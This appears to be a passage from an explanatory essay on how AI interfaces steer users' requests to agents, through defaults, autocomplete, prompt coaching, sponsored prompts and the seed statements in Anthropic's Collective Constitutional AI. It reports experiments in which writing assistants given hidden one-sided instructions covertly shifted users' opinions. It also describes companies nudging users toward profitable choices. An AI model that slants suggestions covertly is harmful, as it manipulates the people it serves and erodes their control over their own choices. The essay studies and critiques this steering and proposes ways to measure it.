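The company can also decide which answer comes first. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) tested placement with search results on four publicly debated topics. People who saw an AI-written summary reported attitudes closer to the summary's stance than people who saw none, and the shift was larger when the summary was at the top of the page than in the middle. Placement didn't have this effect on what people said they would do or which policies they supported. The mother might therefore think better of resorts after seeing them at the top of a menu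 but still ask for a guesthouse.

The company has more room to steer her through wording. "A small place near the beach" and "a beachfront resort" are both reasonable ways to complete "a week by the sea", and the company decides which one appears when she pauses. The words on a control matter too. Far fewer people asked for honesty when using a dial with a "maximize profit" setting than when using written rules.

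Finally, the company can choose which requests trigger a warning. Suppose anyone who asks for a two-star hotel sees the message "Many two-star hotels have no lift." This may well be true, and it would help the mother by reminding her of her father. It would also push her towards more expensive hotels, especially if the company shows no such message about four-star hotels in old buildings without lifts. Steering is hard to detect by reading the interface because the same message can both remind people of something they care about and steer them.

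### Coaching with a declared aim

Some guidance openly steers users toward particular preferences. Researchers at Penn State and Oregon State University built an image generator that comments on the user's prompt before making the picture. Penn State's *Prompt coaching tool raises user awareness of bias in generative AI systems* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for beautiful girls in a forest. A message explains that the prompt reinforces the idea that female beauty is mainly about appearance, and suggests "enchanting individuals in a forest" instead.

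The researchers asked 344 people to generate an image of any character they liked. They randomly assigned each person to this inclusive coaching, to coaching on writing detailed prompts, or to no coaching. People who received the inclusive coaching reported more awareness of algorithmic bias, the tendency of such systems to produce stereotypes, than people who had no coaching. They also felt more able to write effective prompts than people in either other group.

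Both kinds of coaching were more frustrating than no coaching, so being told to be inclusive wasn't the only cause of the frustration. But some complaints were specific to that message. People resented what felt like "a slap on the wrist", and some pointed out that the software flagged their prompts as biased and then produced biased images. One user who asked for "a cute toad" got a warning and suggested new wording. The researchers suggest making the warnings depend more on the subject of the prompt and letting users turn the coaching off.

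The experiment is weaker evidence about what people asked for. The abstract of *Prompt Coaching for Inclusiveness* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) lists only effects on perceptions: awareness, confidence, trust and satisfaction. People who have just read a message about algorithmic bias are likely to report more awareness of it, and people who feel able to write an inclusive prompt may not write one. These results don't show that the prompts became more inclusive, or that anyone would write differently a week later without the coaching.

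If people did adopt the suggested wording, the pictures would probably change. *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025) scored the stereotypes in images from three generators, using 100 requests about places, jobs and personal qualities. Refining the prompts lowered the score by about 61% on average, but it could also make the images less relevant to the request. Peinl (2025), in *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, had a language model rewrite prompts to reduce bias. The images became more varied, but when the original prompt was elaborate, they sometimes departed from what the user had intended.

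As with the hidden rewriting of image prompts, people who wanted something exact are the most likely to lose out. The phrase "enchanting individuals" is fine for someone who wanted any forest scene, but it leaves out the two daughters a father wanted in his picture.

Users of the coaching tool can at least see the reason for each suggestion before deciding whether to reject it. The father, for example, would notice that "girls" had become "individuals". When software suggests wording without a reason, people have less to disagree with.

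### Suggestions that change opinions

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, provided early evidence that suggested wording can influence what people think. They asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The others used a writing assistant built on GPT-3, which suggested how to continue their text whenever they paused. Half of these people got suggestions favoring the view that social media is good, and the other half got suggestions favoring the view that it is bad.

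The researchers only had to give the assistant a hidden instruction to explain why social media is good, or why it is bad, to make it take sides. At first, when someone argued strongly for the other side, the assistant's suggestions switched to that side too. The researchers therefore added a second hidden instruction just before the person's latest sentence, which kept returning the suggestions to the chosen side.

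People who wrote with the assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as people who wrote alone. Some were probably saving effort, since the effect was largest among those who finished fastest. But the effect was also clear among those who spent four to six minutes on the post, and most people didn't accept suggestions blindly. On average, they wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves and took only 11.5% whole from the assistant's suggestions.

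Everyone then answered a survey. Of the people whose assistant had praised social media, 45% said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Survey answers shifted by about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction, less than half the shift in what people wrote. So the text people write with an assistant can exaggerate how far their opinions have moved.

Few of them noticed the slant. The share who said the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced was 10% among people whose view the suggestions supported and 30% among people whose view they opposed.

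This experiment did not measure people's opinions before the task. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues addressed this in the second of two further experiments, which Dolan (2026) describes in detail in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some had an assistant that favoured testing, and some wrote alone. A third group read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing, to test whether the arguments alone could change people's minds. On a five-point scale, people who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone. Reading the list had a smaller effect. Arguments therefore seem to be more persuasive when they appear in the middle of a person's own sentence.

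In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People who wrote with the assistant shifted from their earlier position towards its side, while those who wrote alone did not.

About 30% of the people who had the assistant in the first experiment accepted none of its suggestions, and their attitudes shifted too. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* also reports that roughly three-quarters of the people who had AI help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Rejecting a suggestion evidently doesn't cancel its effect, perhaps because people have to at least glance at it to reject it. If the mother dismisses "with a pool" five times, she may still come to see a pool as a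 normal thing to want.

### Why the warnings failed

The second experiment also tested warnings. Before the writing task, the researchers told some people that the AI would be biased. They told others straight after the task that it had been. Neither message reduced the shift, and Mor Naaman, the senior researcher, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* that "nothing helped".

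The result surprised the team because similar warnings have helped people resist misinformation. One explanation is that people don't know what to correct for. They can check a false claim and discard it, but a suggestion such as "because it violates the Eighth Amendment" can be a fair argument. The bias is in which arguments the assistant offers and which it leaves out, and a general warning doesn't supply the missing ones.

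The failure of the later message is easier to understand, because by then people had already written a short essay in their own name. Williams-Ceci notes that people may infer their attitudes from what they have just written, or adjust them to match it. Patients in the advance-directive trial likewise kept their choices after researchers explained how the forms differed.

A more specific warning might work better. Science News compares the experiment's warning to the standing disclaimers on chatbots, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes." Telling the mother "These suggestions mention resorts more often than guesthouses" would give her a specific bias to correct for. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning has to appear beside each biased suggestion as the person writes. Naaman's own solution is to write down his thoughts before asking AI for help, which is close to what Bond and colleagues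 advise for listing objectives.

The experiments are a limited guide to ordinary products. The researchers deliberately made the assistants one-sided to find out how strong the effect could be. They also measured opinions soon after the writing task, so the results don't show whether the shift fades within days or builds up in people who use the same assistant every day.

### Steering that nobody planned

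An assistant can favour some answers without a hidden instruction to do so. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, each of whom had lived in the same country all their life. Everyone wrote in English, first about a favourite food, public figure and festival or holiday, and then to their boss, in an email asking for two weeks off. Some had completions from GPT-4o as they typed, and the rest had none. The researchers had not told the assistant to take any side.

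For the food essay, the most common suggestions included "is pizza because" and "is sushi because". For the festival essay, they included "festival is christmas". The researchers had considered telling the model to give American suggestions, but its behaviour hardly changed when they tried this. With or without the instruction, it began with Western suggestions and switched to Indian ones once the text included some Indian context.

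With the assistant, the Indian participants wrote more like the Americans. Both their choice of subject and their style changed, and even those who wrote about Indian food and festivals tended to describe them as a Western outsider might. The assistant's suggestions made up about 53% of the text in the Indian participants' essays, compared with 42% for the Americans.

One supporting result is less convincing. The researchers say that Indians had to modify the suggestions significantly more often than Americans, in 63.5% of their essays against 59.4%, and take this as a sign that the suggestions suited Indians less well. But their significance test treats 100 random resamplings of the same essays as separate evidence. Only 144 Indian and 116 American essays were written with the assistant, so a gap of four percentage points could easily be chance. The evidence that the two groups' writing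 became more alike doesn't depend on this comparison.

A company that makes a travel agent can steer users this way without meaning to. If a developer adds ordinary autocomplete to the text box, users see whatever the underlying model tends to suggest. If the model usually continues "a holiday for" with "two adults and two children", families who always travel with grandparents will see a suggestion that leaves the grandparents out. A mother in such a family could accept it without noticing the mistake, because she does have a partner and two children.

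Both this experiment and the one on social media suggest that writers can partly protect themselves by saying early what they want. Unless it was instructed otherwise, the model made suggestions that matched what the writer wanted once the text made that clear. If the mother starts with "my father can't manage stairs", later suggestions are more likely to fit her family. The first suggestion can steer her the most because the software has the least information about her at that point.

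### When somebody pays for the suggestion

A sponsored prompt is a suggested request or follow-up question that an advertiser has paid to place. For example, it tries to get a user to ask an agent for a resort, and the agent then chooses one, whereas an ordinary advertisement tries to get the user to choose a resort themselves.

The usual safeguard is a label such as "Sponsored". It may help more than the warnings about biased AI did, because people are used to discounting advertisements and are more willing to drop a default when they distrust whoever set it. Unlike those warnings, a label also reveals that somebody stands to gain. But it may not be enough, since people in the essay experiments knew that the suggestions were biased and still moved towards them.

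A sponsored suggestion can also lose its label before it reaches the agent. Suppose the mother taps one that reads "Find a beach resort with a children's club." The label was beside the button, but the agent receives only the sentence. As with the preselected four stars, nothing in the sentence shows that she didn't choose the words herself, and the agent may rule out every guesthouse. If it saves the request as a standing preference, next summer's search will start from the advertiser's wording, with no record of its source. A company that sells such prompts could avoid this by keeping the label attached to the text.

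Labels also cover only paid placements. If the company itself earns more from resorts, it can put hotel class at the top of the form, suggest the word "resort" and warn people about cheap hotels, and none of this looks like advertising. The effect on any one customer might be too small to notice. But Science News quotes Naaman as saying that a small shift among many users of the same model could decide an election, and small shifts add up similarly for a business. If a suggestion persuades one extra customer in a hundred to ask for a resort, a company that handles a million requests a year gets 10,000 more requests for resorts.

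The company can also measure this by showing different suggestions to randomly chosen customers and comparing what they book. But it can't tell from bookings alone whether a suggestion reminded people of something they wanted or persuaded them to book it. Either would raise sales, so the company would have little commercial reason to find out which had happened.

### When a group writes the rules

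Groups can also write an AI system's standing rules together, and the organisers must decide what participants see first. The best-documented case is an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults what rules a chatbot should follow, then trained a model on the resulting constitution, a written list of principles.

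Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The organisers began with 21 seed statements, seven of them based on the constitution that Anthropic already used. They included seeds because in pilots without them, people were often confused and proposed things outside the scope of the exercise. The seeds did change what people wrote, as the organisers intended, but it is unclear whether they also changed which values people proposed.

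Software sorted the voters into two groups with different patterns of opinion. To score a statement, the organisers estimated the probability that a member of each group would agree with it, then multiplied the two probabilities. If the estimates were 90% for one group and 80% for the other, the statement would score 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just below the cutoff of about 0.723. This method favours statements that both groups like over those that one group loves and the other rejects.

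Huang and colleagues think the seeds are unlikely to have made a material difference, because 275 statements remained after moderation and only the first few voters were especially likely to see the seeds. They didn't test this, as they could have by giving different seeds to different groups. The evidence from the final constitution is mixed. Nine of the 21 seeds, including five of the seven based on Anthropic's own constitution, reappear almost word for word among its 75 principles.

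| Organisers' seed statement | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Should not be threatening or aggressive | Became a principle |
| Should not endorse torture, slavery or cruelty | Became a principle |
| Should never provide information unless very confident about its validity | Became a principle |
| Should be obedient to the user | Not in the final constitution |
| Should be respectful of non-Western perspectives | Not in the final constitution |
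| Should put individual liberty above collective welfare | Left out because the two groups disagreed |

About one principle in eight can therefore be traced to wording that the organisers supplied, but the seeds don't seem to have had an advantage in the voting. Nine of the 21 seeds passed, or 43%. This is about the same as the rate for all statements, a little under half of which passed, since the median score of 0.70 was slightly below the cutoff. Almost anyone would support many of the successful seeds, and participants might well have proposed them anyway. The organisers merged five of the nine with similar statements in the pool.

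The seeds' influence on what participants wrote is harder to rule out. The organisers required everyone to vote on at least 30 statements before adding one, or on every available statement if there were fewer, so the first participants had to vote on all 21 seeds before writing anything. Later participants voted on statements by people who had gone through the same process. Voting first, instead of writing their own list first, could have narrowed what participants thought of, even if it gave no seed an advantage in the vote.

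The instructions also told participants that the rules were "contributed by people like you". This was true of most statements but not of the seeds, which came from the researchers running the project. Marking the seeds as the project's own examples would have been more accurate and might have made participants more willing to disagree with them.

Besides choosing the seeds, the organisers removed statements they judged irrelevant, such as a rule that the AI should report illegal activity, which the model had no way to do. They set the length of the new constitution to match the number of ideas in Anthropic's. They also merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions to "choose the response that" had some quality. Huang and colleagues describe these choices openly. They tried to keep changes small and had several people work independently on the merging.

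Later researchers still treated the result as partly the organisers' work. *C3AI* (2025), a framework for writing and evaluating such constitutions, collected principles from several sources. Its researchers dropped the final public constitution, noting that it had been created by modifying what the crowd wrote. They kept the crowd's original statements that had drawn the most agreement and disagreement. These statements better record what participants voted on, but they can't show what participants would have written from a blank page.

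A company that asks its staff to write shared rules for a workplace agent would face the same problem on a smaller scale. It could ask each person for a few rules before showing any examples, or show different teams different examples and see whether their rules differ.

### Testing for steering in an agent's instructions

None of the experiments on coaching, writing suggestions or seed statements measured the instructions people give to an agent, which is the main gap in this evidence. The dial experiments come closer because people told a program what to do, but the program only reported die rolls.

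The effect on instructions to agents could be smaller than the essay experiments suggest. Jakesch and colleagues chose social media as their topic partly because people's views on it weren't too entrenched. Many people know more about what they want from their own holiday than about what they think of fracking, and an autocomplete suggestion is unlikely to make someone who hates flying forget that. On the other hand, a request to an agent may be only a sentence or two long, so a single accepted phrase can make up much of it. Unlike an essay, the request can also lead directly to a booking.

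The method from Williams-Ceci and colleagues' second experiment would suit this question well. Researchers could ask people what they want from a holiday and, a few weeks later, have them write instructions for an AI travel agent. Some would see suggestions that favour resorts, some would see suggestions that favour guesthouses, and the rest would see none. If a suggestion led someone to request a pool they had mentioned in the survey, the suggestion probably reminded them. If people who had never mentioned a pool asked for one much more often after seeing resort suggestions than after seeing guesthouse suggestions, that would be evidence of steering.

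The earlier survey would need to use an open question, since a list of possible wishes could itself plant the idea of a pool. People also forget to mention things in surveys, so a wish that appears only in the later request isn't always new. Comparing randomly assigned groups mostly solves this problem, because people in every group should have forgotten about as much. The researchers would also need to record what the agent booked. If it chose the same guesthouse whether or not the request mentioned a pool, the suggestion would have changed only the wording of the request.

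## When is guidance help, and when is it manipulation?

Suppose the mother complains that the travel form led her to ask for a four-star hotel. If she formed that preference only while filling in the form, there is no uninfluenced request to compare her answer with. Removing the slot would only return her to the empty box, which also influenced her, since it led her to leave out the stairs.

*Measuring Constructed Preferences* (Payne, Bettman and Schkade, 1999) compares measuring such preferences to architecture rather than archaeology, because whoever asks the question helps to build the answer and doesn't just dig up an existing one. The paper proposes a "building code" for asking well. People who ask questions can't avoid influencing the answers, but we can still blame them for doing it badly.

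Philosophers and economists have disagreed for more than twenty years about what makes this kind of influence acceptable. Most of them had well-meaning governments and employers in mind, so their arguments don't always apply to a company that earns more from some answers than from others.

### Somebody has to arrange the cafeteria

Much of the debate goes back to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler. Their paper *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (2003) describes a cafeteria director who notices that customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. She could start the line with the food she thinks is best for them, pick the order at random, try to make them as obese as possible, or give them what they would choose on their own. The last option may be impossible, though it seems the most respectful. If the order changes what people take, there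 may be nothing they would choose on their own.

Sunstein and Thaler conclude that the cafeteria director can't avoid influencing people and should therefore try to do them good, while leaving every dish available. In their 2008 book *Nudge*, they added that the aim is to make people "better off, as judged by themselves".

In a 2010 essay quoted in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (Collins, 2018), the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch accept that a nudge hardly affects people's freedom, since all the options remain. But they argue that it can reduce people's autonomy, meaning their control over their own evaluations and deliberation. A default pushes people towards an option without giving them a reason to choose it, so their choice partly reflects the designer's tactics.

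Hausman and Welch give the example of a government that flashes "Brush your teeth!" on television too briefly for viewers to notice. The message forces nobody to do anything, and it is good for people's teeth. But they think it could threaten liberty, in a broad sense, more than punishing drivers who don't wear seat belts, because a driver who buckles up to avoid a fine has at least decided to do so.

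They consider nudges permissible where some influence is unavoidable, and they object less to measures that counteract people's weaknesses without favouring any option, such as a cooling-off period or a rule that everyone must make an active choice. But they insist that deliberate influence differs from accidental influence of the same strength, because it imposes one person's will on another.

Sunstein (2016) replies in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction* that people always exercise their agency within some choice architecture. In *Misconceptions about nudges*, he adds that many nudges, such as calorie labels and risk warnings, leave people better able to choose for themselves.

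This is a good defence of a form that asks about stairs, but a weaker one of preselecting four stars, because the mother learns nothing about hotels from that except perhaps that somebody recommends these. The argument that influence is unavoidable also doesn't justify every kind of influence. Some hotel has to come first on the list, but the company doesn't have to choose the one that pays it the highest commission.

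### Is there a true preference underneath?

Other critics attacked the words "as judged by themselves". People's judgements vary with how somebody presents the options, so the designer needs to know which judgement counts. One answer is to treat the effects of presentation as mistakes and work out what the person would have chosen without them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that this assumes a perfectly rational agent with stable preferences, trapped inside each person's error-prone psychology. They don't think psychology supports this assumption.

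In one experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. The two figures are inconsistent, but the experiment doesn't show whether the first is too high or the second too low. If the mother would choose four stars on one form and three on another, there may likewise be no fact about which form misled her.

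Infante and colleagues also imagine a customer they call SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, but otherwise ordinary tastes. The position of the cream cake on the counter could easily still affect him, because being good at reasoning doesn't settle how much to want cake.

They do accept that some choices are mistakes, such as picking the more expensive of two suppliers that sell identical electricity, or paying more for the same room on another website.

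In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) responds by separating easy cases from hard ones. Luke wants to take his heart medicine but forgets, and his doctor's text messages remind him. Joan wants to drink less but struggles to, so she welcomes a campaign that helps. Both can judge the nudge by what they already wanted.

Mary's case is harder because she prefers whichever health plan her employer enrols her in, whether it is a cheap one with limited cover or an expensive one with better cover. Sunstein concedes that a designer can't use her judgement to choose between these plans, though it could still be used to rule out a plan she disliked. The designer would have to investigate which plan is better for people like Mary, or find out what well-informed people pick when they have to make an active choice.

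Sugden (2017), in a reply with the same title, doubts that people's judgements settle even after the nudge. Suppose a doctor emphasises the benefits of an operation and the patient agrees to it. Shortly before the operation, the patient reads a website that emphasises the risks, and now regrets agreeing. Since the patient's judgement depends on the presentation, it can't determine which presentation the doctor should have used.

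Hausman earlier defended the search for people's underlying preferences, but *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (Hausman, 2022) accepts that Infante and colleagues are right about the inner agent and proposes relying on rules of thumb instead. For example, fruit is healthier than chocolate mousse, health is good for people, and mousse has no comparably important advantage. Hausman thinks this is enough to justify putting the fruit in front, but not banning mousse, which may suit some people better. The dispute isn't over, since *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends a version of the older approach that doesn't need an inner agent.

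Sunstein's account fits the mother's concern about stairs, which needed only a reminder, while Infante and colleagues seem right about the four stars. Rules of thumb don't help much with hotel class, because no generalisation about families shows that four stars are better for them than three. Hausman also assumes that whoever does the nudging has the authority to promote people's well-being, which a travel company doesn't obviously have. The company has to put some option first, but that doesn't give it a reason to favour expensive hotels.

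### Four tests, and where they fail

Even without agreement on the theory, a designer can ask some practical questions. Did users know about the influence? Could they easily undo it? Did they approve of it afterwards? Did the designer gain from it?

Disclosure is appealing because the mother can hardly accuse the company of tricking her if it explained what it was doing. A 2011 report from Britain's House of Lords proposed judging nudges partly by how covert they are.

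However, people can know about an influence and still be affected by it. In *Warning*, by Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, Carnegie Mellon alumni and New York Times readers filled in hypothetical advance directives. One form had comfort preselected for five specific treatments, and the other had life extension preselected. Without a warning, the share of people choosing comfort differed by 17 percentage points between the two forms. Among people who first read about both forms and how they worked, it still differed by 10 points.

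Steffel, Williams and Pogacar, in *Ethically Deployed Defaults*, found that disclosing the purpose of a default did not reduce its effect. In one experiment, 817 people imagined renting a flat with optional energy-saving upgrades. They kept 11.2 upgrades on average when the rent included them by default, and chose 5.5 when they had to add them. The gap was about the same whether the landlord explained the purpose of the default before or after they chose. It persisted even when the landlord admitted to wanting the upgrades for a tax break.

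People who heard the explanation before choosing did rate the landlord's conduct as more ethical, and they were more willing to deal with the landlord again. A travel company could therefore disclose its default, gain some trust, and sell nearly as many four-star hotels as before. *Transparent defaulting* even reports that explaining how a default works can make it more effective.

Sunstein and Thaler's position depends on people being able to opt out easily. A company that hides the cheaper hotels behind six menus fails this test. The test is less useful for detecting influences that people could undo but don't. Loewenstein and colleagues told people how the defaults had worked, then gave them a fresh form with nothing preselected. Everyone had to answer again, so keeping the old answer was no easier than changing it. The treatment choices of the two default groups still differed by 11 points.

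An influence can be unacceptable even when the person is free to refuse. Hausman points out that Thaler and Sunstein's broad definition of a nudge could include slipping valium into a rich uncle's dinner before asking him for a loan, which he could still refuse.

The test of later approval doesn't work in Mary's case, because she would approve of either health plan. Patients in the advance-directive trial were also about equally satisfied whichever form they received. For some decisions, approval comes too late. Hausman notes that people who join a retirement plan by default may take decades to form a settled view of whether it helped them. Sunstein admits to some discomfort about nudges that succeed by changing what people want, and recalls the end of George Orwell's *1984*, where the hero has learned to love Big Brother. But the test is still useful. If half the customers dislike their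 four-star hotels, the company has no excuse to keep preselecting those hotels.

The remaining test is whether the designer gains from the guidance. Sunstein compares a good nudge to a GPS device, which picks the route but leaves the destination to the driver. If a petrol station paid the device's maker to send drivers on a longer route past it, most drivers would feel cheated, even if they arrived on time.

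But a company can profit from a question that customers need. Hotels with lifts may cost more, so a travel company could earn more by asking about stairs, and the question would still help the mother. Guidance can also steer people without earning anyone a profit, as it did when a writing assistant suggested pizza to people in India.

People do seem to care about motives. In another of Steffel and colleagues' experiments, renters chose an average of 4.9 luxury upgrades when they learned how the landlord wanted to influence them, compared with 6.1 when they didn't. The same information didn't change how many environmentally friendly upgrades they chose. But it reduced luxury upgrades whether or not they were the default, so the default still had its effect. Learning about the company's commission might make the mother warier of four-star hotels, but she might still be more likely to book one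 if the form had preselected it.

Failing one test is therefore a reason to look more closely, and failing several is a stronger reason. A default that the company hides, makes hard to change and profits from is manipulation by almost any definition. Passing all four tests doesn't prove that guidance is harmless, because none of them measures how much it changed people's answers.

### Measuring help and steering separately

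A designer can measure that with two numbers: help, which is the rise in coverage when people use the guidance, and steering, which is the gap in content between two versions of the guidance that lean in opposite directions.

To measure how much the form helps, researchers could survey people about their wishes in advance, as in the proposed test for resort suggestions, then randomly give some people the empty box and others the form. If people included 40% of their earlier wishes in their instructions when using the empty box and 60% when using the form, the form's help would be 20 percentage points.

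A survey taken afterwards would give the form credit for helping people express preferences that it had created.

Measuring steering requires two forms that differ only in which answer they favor. In the advance-directive trial, among patients who returned a completed form, 77% chose comfort when it was preselected and 43% did when life extension was preselected, so steering was 77 − 43 = 34 percentage points. A score of 0 would mean that the preselected answer made no difference, and 100 would mean that it fully determined whether patients chose comfort.

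Comparing two openly slanted forms avoids having to decide what a neutral form would look like. It also avoids having to decide which answer is right, which the mug experiment shows may be impossible. Comparing each form with the unmarked one would treat the unmarked form as neutral, although it listed comfort first. A designer should also count the people who gave up on the form, which cuts the trial's figure to 19 points.

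One form can score high on both measures because they concern different things. Help depends on whether a person's wishes get into the instructions at all, while steering depends on which answers the form favours. Both slanted forms in the trial got many patients to put an overall goal and their views on five treatments in writing, which is a considerable help to doctors and relatives. The same forms also moved the choice of goal by 34 points. (The trial didn't measure coverage, so nobody can put a number on the help.)

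The same could happen with a travel form. Suppose one version suggests a resort suite, another suggests a guesthouse room, and both ask whether anyone in the group has trouble with stairs. Either version might raise coverage by 20 points, while the share of people requesting a resort might differ by 30 points between them. Measuring only coverage would miss that difference.

Designers should measure steering separately for each question, because it can vary a lot within one form. In Loewenstein and colleagues' experiment, people chose an overall goal for their care as well as specific treatments. Without a warning, 81.7% chose comfort as their goal on one form and 78.2% on the other, a gap of 3.5 points that could easily be chance. The gap for specific treatments was 17 points. Most of these people apparently knew what they wanted overall but were less sure about treatments such as dialysis.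 A travel form might similarly have little effect on how many travellers people enter but a large effect on the hotel class they choose.

A large gap isn't always important. Steffel and colleagues offered people free hot chocolate, with a sign explaining the default and its purpose. When whipped cream came by default, 90% had it, compared with 2% when they had to ask for it. That 88-point gap is far larger than the 34-point gap among the patients, but it concerns something that matters much less.

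The steering score can also miss a topic that both versions of a form omit. If neither version of a travel form mentions stairs, people using either one will probably forget them about equally often, and the gap will be close to zero. Only the coverage figure would reveal the problem. The score also cannot identify which individuals the form influenced. The company would know that hotel class was easy to influence, but not whether this mother had wanted four stars all along.

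### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Asking people to write freely before they see any suggestions is probably the most promising safeguard. Bond and colleagues advise this, though they never tested the order. The experiment by Loewenstein and colleagues offers some indirect support. A blank form didn't remove the influence of an earlier slanted one, so an empty box is likely to be more useful before the suggestions than after them.

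Steffel and colleagues provide more direct evidence that putting a preference into words helps. They think defaults work partly because people look for reasons to keep the default before they consider the alternative. When they encouraged people to explain why they would prefer one option or the other, the default had less effect. Unlike people writing freely, these participants were shown both options. For hotel class, the result suggests replacing the preselected answer with a question such as "Would you prefer three stars or four, and why?" This takes longer to answer, so it makes sense only for choices that matter.

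A second safeguard is to mark which words came from the software. The results on disclosure suggest that this won't help the person writing the instructions much, since they may trust the company more without resisting its suggestions any better. It could help the agent more, because the agent could then treat a default the user left unchanged as less firm than an answer the user picked. Nobody seems to have tested whether agents use such labels sensibly. An agent could ignore a preselected answer that the mother had read and agreed with.

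Designers can also randomize the order of the options. The best-known evidence that order matters comes from elections, where *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* describes the effect of candidates' order on the ballot as small but well documented. Like showing each person different examples, random ordering influences different people toward different options, but it doesn't reduce the influence on any one person.

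Sunstein and Thaler mention random order as one of the cafeteria director's choices but doubt that anyone would recommend it. Their doubt makes sense for a director who knows that fruit is healthier than cake and wants her customers to be well. It makes less sense for a travel company that doesn't know whether a family would be happier in a resort or a guesthouse, and earns more from the resort. For that choice, random order seems fairer than the company's judgement. The question about stairs should still appear early for everybody.

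Random order would also let the company calculate its steering score with almost no extra work, by comparing the requests of customers who saw resorts first with those of customers who saw guesthouses first.
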